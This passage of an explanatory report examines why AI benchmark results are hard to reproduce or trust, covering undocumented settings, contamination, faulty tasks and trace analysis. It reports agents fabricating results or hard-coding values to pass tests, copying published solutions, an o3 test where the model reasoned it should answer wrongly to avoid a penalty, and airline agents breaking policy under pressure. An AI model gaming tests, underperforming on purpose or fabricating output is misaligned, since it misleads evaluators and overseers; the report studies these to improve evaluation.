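On the same text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. The older OPT-6.7B has 10.86 per token. Comparing OPT's per-token figure with Llama's per-word figure would give a gap of about 2 instead of 5.4.

Version 0.2.0 of the schema, which is on Hugging Face, requires the source, model and results but not the configuration. This lets the database include old results, such as both of LLaMA-65B's conflicting MMLU scores, but many of its records lack the details needed for a rerun because nobody recorded them. Averaged over the 31 formats, only 23% of records give the temperature and 27% give the platform. When every result is counted equally, 2% give the platform.

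Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a website that makes these gaps visible. For each result, it shows:

- whether settings needed for a rerun are missing
- how well the benchmark's documentation explains it
- who reported the score
- whether scores from different sources or setups diverge

Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% were missing at least one setting needed to rerun the evaluation. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both developers and outside evaluators, the developers had reported none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators had reported 16.6% of them.

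The 96.5% is the share of scores with missing information, and many of those scores might still be reproducible. Complete information wouldn't guarantee a match either. For ordinary tests, the check looks only for the temperature and the output limit, not hardware, so it would miss the effect Anthropic measured. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs both projects, now asks developers to disclose more, including the reasoning budget, the harness version and the number of attempts. Adding memory limits to that list would be an easy improvement.

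Reuel and colleagues also found that independent checks are rare, with only 1.8% of pairs having results from more than one party. Of 181 groups of results in which several organizations reported the same metric, 52% contained differences of more than 5%. That threshold does not account for chance, so the finding is less alarming than it sounds. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, a difference of three tasks exceeds the threshold.

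In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. Comments closed on March 31.

The International Network's guide from July builds on the draft. It tells testers to keep full logs, including those of any model used as a judge, and to record the model version, provider, exact version of the code and all settings. It does not cover agent tests, although it says many of the practices apply to them too. A team repeating an agent test therefore needs another source of advice on memory and time limits.

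### Joint tests by national institutes

The same network has run joint testing exercises. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the third, which tested agents, in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode. They agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then varied a different part of the setup.

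This is an efficient way to find out which settings matter, but it provides less evidence on how closely institutes agree when they run the same test. Measuring that agreement would require several institutes to repeat the whole baseline independently and publish the differences.

The full report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why a success rate alone is a poor check on whether two setups match. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents often found a workaround, such as starting Python from the command line. Success rates fell somewhat, but on Intercode one model used 13 times as many tokens and the other 120 times as many. A second team that had forgotten to install the tool might first notice the mistake from its token costs.

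Faults in the environment were also common. UK AISI reports that the agents ran into bugs in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. In Intercode, an automated scan found failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks (those the agents solved less than half the time) but in very few easy ones. The missing connection may partly explain why these tasks were hard, and another team that allowed internet access could get a much higher score.

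The two accounts of the exercise contradict each other on how temperature affects the models. In UK AISI's summary, Model F gets worse as the temperature rises and Model E is largely unaffected. In the full report, Model E gets worse above 0.85 and Model F is less sensitive. Somebody may have swapped the names, but outsiders can't check by rerunning the tests because the institutes haven't revealed which models they used.

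Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a later joint test with more realistic tasks and tools. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) is a joint assessment by the British and American institutes. It names the model tested, which is a clear improvement for anyone who wants to repeat the work.

### How open should the records be?

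Publishing everything makes results easiest to check, but it can spoil the benchmark. In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents found the correct answer online, either in a copy of the dataset or in a research paper. Published traces add to the risk because they contain the tasks and often the solutions, and future models may be trained on them.

HAL shares all its traces, which include 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, but encrypts them before uploading. Encryption keeps automated collectors of training text from picking up the answers by accident, but it won't stop a developer who wants to cheat if the key is easy to get.

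Keeping the tasks secret gives stronger protection. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a testing program that NIST launched in July 2026, in which developers don't see the test data in advance. The first tests are for models that process images as well as text. But outsiders can't check secret tasks for mistakes, so grading errors as large as those in CORE-Bench Hard could easily remain.

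Evaluators also have reasons other than contamination to keep traces secret. Traces may contain customers' data or a company's private prompts, and a trace of a successful cyberattack could help a criminal.

Researchers who study safety have the strongest case for openness. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's suggestion to release transcripts and argues that releasing them should be a prerequisite for evaluating agents' safety. Without transcripts, the researchers could not have counted the airline agents' rule violations.

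Most of these aims are compatible. Testers can publish the code, versions, settings and resource limits without giving away any answers, so secrecy about the settings is hard to justify. They can also publish each task's result under a neutral label, which lets a second team see whether its agent failed on the same tasks. They can share full traces with an independent team under a confidentiality agreement, and release them publicly once the benchmark has retired the tasks. All this takes more work than uploading every file at once.

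### When upkeep ends

Even a fully documented evaluation becomes harder to repeat over time. HELM is in maintenance mode, and volunteers look after it as their time allows. The code and old results remain available, and the volunteers still accept software fixes and contributions of notable models and scenarios. Other teams can therefore use HELM to produce new results, but they have to publish them elsewhere.

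HELM's core software will probably work for a long time. According to its maintenance policy, however, many scenarios and models depend on outside interfaces that may change, and companies may withdraw models. Once a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat the model's results or run it on new prompts, though researchers can still apply new metrics to its stored completions. Pythia's empty answers were discovered because HELM had kept the completions and anyone can still run the model.

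IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the cost of reproducing the results in the Every Eval Ever database at up to $370,000, not counting agents, reasoning models or repeated runs.

Before HAL's pause, Kapoor and colleagues planned to spend two years adding benchmarks and new models. HAL will probably become outdated sooner than HELM because its tests also depend on live websites, scaffolds and the libraries that connect them. Its old scores remain a valid record of what the agents did at the time, but a score from 2027 might not be comparable with them.

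Anyone who resumes the leaderboard, or starts a copy of it, should therefore rerun a few of the old agents with the new ones. If the old agents score about the same as before, the new results can go in the same table. At Ndzomga's median prices, rerunning three agents on seven of HAL's benchmarks would cost about $2,400. At least one of the rerun agents should use an open model such as DeepSeek R1, since its developer can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

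## What a score is evidence of

Rerunning old agents can confirm that a benchmark still produces the same scores, but not that those scores are right. The official scaffold for τ-bench Airline included a file of solved examples, some of which were tasks from the test itself. Any team that downloaded the scaffold would have reproduced the same inflated scores. A faulty grader can also make scores consistently too low. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a programming task that asks for a single space where the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails no matter who runs the test.

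These scores are reproducible but have poor construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, gives the example of an intelligence test. A model that does well on the test is in some sense intelligent if the test has high construct validity, but otherwise the high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

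Validity also depends on what people conclude from the score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three conclusions: that the agent has the ability being tested, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent is safe to deploy. If an agent repairs 70% of the bugs in SWE-bench, that is good evidence that it can write code that passes the benchmark's tests, but weaker evidence that it can do a programmer's job. The paper cites METR's finding that the projects' maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass, often because the code is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions.

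### Contamination and training on the test

A model is contaminated if its training data included the test questions or their answers. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created the worst case by training small models of older designs, all under 250 million parameters, on HELM Lite's public test sets. In one experiment they trained on nine of the ten tests (counting search queries with and without a source passage as two tests) and held back OpenBookQA, which has elementary science questions. The table compares one of these models, a 69-million-parameter version of BART, with the best results on HELM Lite's leaderboard in May 2025.

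| Test | Best model on the leaderboard | Small model trained on the test sets |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| LegalBench (legal interpretation) | 75.7% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| OpenBookQA (held back) | 97.2% | 0% |

The small model outscored the leading models on all nine tests it had trained on but scored near zero on the tenth, which was held out of training. (The paper's text gives 6.8% for the held-out test, but that is still far worse than guessing.) Since the questions are multiple choice, a score near zero suggests that the model didn't answer in the right format.

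Real contamination is rarely this extreme. Hasan and colleagues trained this model for 50 passes over the data so that it would memorize the answers. A large commercial model's training data may include some of the questions once or twice among a vast amount of other text, and the model can also answer questions that weren't in that data. The experiment shows that a top score on a public test needn't reflect any ability, but it doesn't measure how much contamination inflates the scores of ordinary models.

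OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives direct evidence that leading models remember some of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns to try to draw out what they remembered. Each model could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 could see the official fixes, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5's questions hadn't given too much away.

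Besides contamination, the benchmark had faulty tasks. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks. One task's tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks that OpenAI selected, and amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Most of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in tasks that a model could hardly solve without luck or memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required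 but the description did not, along with the software version that had introduced it.

OpenAI concluded that further gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected real improvements in programming ability, and stopped reporting the score. This is convincing for the strongest models. But OpenAI published examples of contamination rather than a rate, so nobody can subtract the effect of contamination from an existing score. The benchmark may still be useful for comparing scaffolds that use the same model, since the model has memorized the same material in each case.

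### Defective tasks

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, then withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. According to The Decoder, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks flawed, while five experienced developers judged 34.1% flawed. The two reviews agreed on 74% of the cases they examined. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable as written. Its figure may be lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete solutions pass. Even so, experts disagree about what counts as a defect.

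Two audits of τ-bench Airline came closer to agreement. A team at Amazon found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues, who didn't know of that work until later, found errors in 25. They agreed on 41 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues sorted the errors into three kinds:

- In nine tasks, the expected actions broke the airline's own policy, for example by cancelling a booking that didn't qualify.
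- In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database or the grader was wrong, as when a customer's name differed between records.

Leaving out the faulty half of the tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Average pass^5 on the faulty half must therefore have been only about 1.6%. Almost no agent could reliably pass those tasks, which is what we would expect if the answer key was wrong.

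Faulty tasks can distort other metrics too. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents looked better calibrated on the 26 tasks that passed Amazon's audit than on all 50. Suppose an agent is 80% confident on every task and solves 80% of the sound ones, but the grader accepts its work on only 10% of the 24 faulty ones. Its success rate on the full benchmark is 46%, so it seems overconfident by 34 percentage points despite being perfectly calibrated on the sound tasks. Consistency did not reliably improve on the 26 tasks, which is unsurprising because an agent that always fails a task still counts as consistent.

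*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough audit, which found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some of those tasks had more than one defect.

| Defect | Tasks | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagree | 16 | In one task, the tests required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this |
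| The task has changed since release | 12 | A software package, website or interface that the task relies on has changed |
| The environment is inadequate | 8 | A correct solution needs more memory, storage or time than the task allows |

Buchanan and colleagues repaired the tasks and ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points, mostly upward. Five tasks accounted for nearly two thirds of the total change, with pass rates rising from 15% or lower to above 50%. The two weakest agents did slightly worse after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so these agents had little to gain, and some repairs made the tests stricter.

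Even a sound task may measure something other than what people assume. On the repaired benchmark, more than half of the failed attempts ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's own scaffold, but most of the gap disappeared when the agents had 32 times as long. The original gap was therefore good evidence that Codex was faster, but not that it could solve more tasks.

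The audits of τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified may have made agents look too good, because both concentrated on failures. Kirgis and colleagues started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, and told the models helping them to skip any attempt that had passed. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 had trouble with. Examining failures is an efficient way to find graders that reject correct work, but it can't find graders that accept incorrect work. A fair audit would also examine a random sample of passes.

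### Shortcuts

An agent can also pass a sound task without doing the work the task is meant to test. On CORE-Bench, where agents have to run the code behind a scientific paper, Kapoor and colleagues found several that didn't. o4-mini was supposed to read an axis label off a finished figure, but searched for it in the code instead. On another task, it guessed which of two methods used more energy based on how such methods usually behave. DeepSeek V3 couldn't get a script to run, so it edited the file to insert made-up results. On SciCode, some agents hard-coded plausible values to pass the tests.

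Finding a published answer seems to have been less common. The eight cases on AssistantBench come from at most 396 attempts, or about 2%. Agents also didn't always use the answers they found. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer in a copy of the dataset and carried on without using it, and GPT-4.1 did much the same with an answer in a paper's summary. A program that only searched the traces for the correct answer would have counted both as cheating.

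Kirgis and colleagues disagree with people who argue that any success counts and that a clever shortcut is itself a sign of ability. They argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so what matters is whether the success would carry over to other settings. For example, some models copied SWE-Bench Pro solutions from the project's later history, which wouldn't work on a customer's new bug because there is no later history to copy from. Reading an axis label in the code is harder to classify, because it breaks the rules of CORE-Bench but a scientist who only wanted to know the label might do the same.

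### Reading traces as a measurement

A pass rate doesn't reveal shortcuts, so testers have to look for them in the traces. HAL's traces are far too long for people to read in full. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool from the research group Transluce, to analyse 1,634 traces from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench. Docent has a language model read each trace and flag a specified behaviour.

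The behaviour has to be defined in a rubric that leaves little to the model's judgment. A question such as "Did the agent use its tools badly?" is too vague. For AssistantBench, the rubric counted a tool failure only if the agent failed at the same navigation step at least twice in a row without changing its approach. The researchers then read a sample of the flagged traces themselves to measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision was 87% for instruction violations on AssistantBench (49 traces), 94% for a similar rubric on τ-bench (36 traces) and 100% for a rubric on CORE-Bench about agents checking their own work (31 traces).

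High precision doesn't show how many cases the model missed. To measure recall, the share of real cases that it flags, people would also have to read many unflagged traces, which Kapoor and colleagues considered impractical. If both figures are known, the true number of cases is

real cases = flagged cases × precision / recall

If 100 cases are flagged with a precision of 87%, 87 of the flags are correct. The total number of real cases would then be about 145 if recall is 60%, or 92 if recall is 95%. If recall is unknown, the number of flags is only a rough guide to how common a behaviour is.

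The next step is to compare how often the behaviour occurs in failed and successful attempts. The table shows this comparison for two rubrics. An environmental barrier is an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing software package.

| Benchmark | Barrier, failed attempts | Barrier, successful attempts | Tool failure, failed attempts | Tool failure, successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
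| AssistantBench | 56% | 2% | 32% | 25% |
| SciCode | 44% | 28% | 98% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 40% | 11% | 90% | 84% |

The figure of roughly 40% mentioned earlier is based on the first column of percentages, but the environment didn't necessarily cause all of those failures. On SciCode, where success means solving at least one part of a task, more than a quarter of the successful attempts also met a barrier. The very large difference on AssistantBench comes largely from the rubric, which flagged only attempts that ended without a final answer and wasn't covered by the published precision checks. Counting only failed attempts would be even more misleading for tool failures, which occurred in 98% of failed attempts on SciCode and 100% of successful ones.

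Reading traces also exposed the leak in the τ-bench scaffold, after Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on tests with the scaffold. They discarded all of the scaffold's results. The scores alone would not have revealed the leak, since a high score from a leak looks like any other. Scores alone also would not reveal that a model failed on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would bring a penalty.

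The model reading the traces makes mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues measured those mistakes in their τ-bench audit, treating their own manual review as correct. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. Either model would be a poor replacement for human judgment but a useful filter, because people can discard a false alarm much faster than they can find a fault unaided.

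How much false alarms and missed cases matter depends on the purpose of the analysis, which *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deciding first. Someone looking for agents that delete databases can tolerate many false alarms but not a missed deletion. Someone estimating how often agents take shortcuts needs to know both error rates.

### Equal scores and unequal harm

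Traces are also the best way to tell failures apart. Suppose two airline agents each complete 60 of 100 requests. The first hands the other 40 to a human, at $5 per request. The second hands over 35 and books five flights with the wrong card, and each mistake costs the airline $500. Both agents score 60%, but the first agent's failures cost $200 and the second's cost $2,675.

HAL's traces contain examples of such mistakes. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100. These cases come from the scaffold with the leaked examples, so they can't establish how often each model makes such mistakes. But the leak doesn't excuse the mistakes, because it should have made the tasks easier.

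Agents with similar scores can also differ in how they respond to pressure. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 sound τ-bench tasks in which the simulated customer keeps pushing for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5 on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them by pass^5 would not have seen this difference.

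A separate safety score helps, but only with the kinds of harm its designers thought of. Someone still has to read some of the traces to find other kinds of harm.

### Are errors harmless if the ranking is stable?

Faulty tasks may not matter much for a leaderboard, because if they lower every agent's score by a similar amount, the best agent still comes first. The Terminal-Bench audit seems to support this, since the rank correlation between the original and repaired versions was 0.958.

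That figure allows more movement than it suggests. When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of agents and d is how many places each one moved. With 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to 48. Twelve agents moving two places each would give that total. No agent moved more than three places, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 climbed three. The correlation is high partly because the agents ranged from very weak to very strong, and no plausible set of repairs would put the weakest ahead of the strongest. Some of the movement may also be due to chance, since each version required new runs.

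Errors change a ranking when they affect agents unequally, and shortcuts are especially likely to do this because only some models take them. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in its index of coding agents because models could copy solutions on SWE-Bench Pro. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. The two tests contain different tasks, so the change in scores doesn't isolate the effect of shortcuts, but it shows that one questionable test in an index can decide the order of leading agents.

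Ranks are enough for drawing up a shortlist, or for checking whether a new model is clearly better than an old one, provided that the errors affect all agents about equally and the gaps are large. They are not enough for decisions that depend on the score itself:

- A company deciding whether to use an agent at all needs to know if it solves 40% or 80% of requests. Being the best of 19 agents is no help if all of them are too unreliable.
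- A developer deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards may compare its score with a threshold. Faulty tasks could keep a dangerous model below the threshold without changing its rank.
- Researchers who track progress need to know whether scores have stopped rising because models have stopped improving or because the remaining tasks are broken.

On τ-bench, pass^5 for all three groups would have been about half what it should have been, even if the ranking had been perfectly stable.

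### Held-out tasks, item-level data and checklists

The best protection against contamination is to test models on tasks they can't have seen. Some benchmarks keep their tasks private, and others, such as LiveCodeBench, regularly add new ones. A tester can also use new tasks to estimate contamination in an old benchmark. If a model solves 80% of the public tasks and 65% of new ones from the same source, memory may account for some or all of the 15-point difference. With 200 tasks of each kind, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about 6 to 24 points. The new tasks could be harder, so the tester should include a model that finished training before the public tasks appeared. A similar drop in that model's score would suggest that the cause is difficulty rather than memory.

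Held-out tasks can still have defects, which are easier to find when testers publish results for each task. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that this should be the norm, and they have built an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test items. Suppose five of ten agents pass a task. The task is probably sound if those are the five strongest agents, but if they are the five weakest, something is probably wrong with it, perhaps a grader that rejects a better solution. The pass rate is 50% in both cases, so readers need each agent's result to tell them apart.

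Jiang and colleagues consider two objections to releasing such data, that it could contaminate future models and that it creates work for researchers. They consider both manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on untrustworthy claims. Releasing only a list of which agents passed which tasks largely avoids contamination. The list is enough to find suspicious tasks, though not to explain what is wrong with them.

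Designers can catch some defects before release with a checklist. *Measuring what Matters* includes one for benchmarks in general, and Zhu and colleagues published one for agent benchmarks, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, in 2025. The agent checklist covers task validity and outcome validity. Roughly, task validity means that an agent can pass a task only if it has the intended ability, and outcome validity means that the grader correctly recognizes success. For the airline agent, a designer would check that the policy allows the expected booking change and that the grader accepts every correct way of making it.

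Checks before release are not enough. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, checks by language models and attempts to exploit its tests, yet within months users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. Some tasks had broken only after release, when outside software changed. Buchanan and colleagues therefore recommend checking benchmarks continuously. In their system, language models compare each task with its traces and users' reports, a program reruns the reference solution, and human maintainers approve any repair.

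Human review is essential. Judged against the final list of 28 repaired tasks, the system had 57% precision and 71% recall, equivalent to flagging 35 tasks, 20 of them correctly. It did better on 34 tasks from another collection, where people confirmed 12 of its 14 flags. But they also found faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer in a biology test. Rerunning a reference solution can't reveal that kind of error, because the solution and the grader may share the same mistake, so finding it takes someone who knows the subject.
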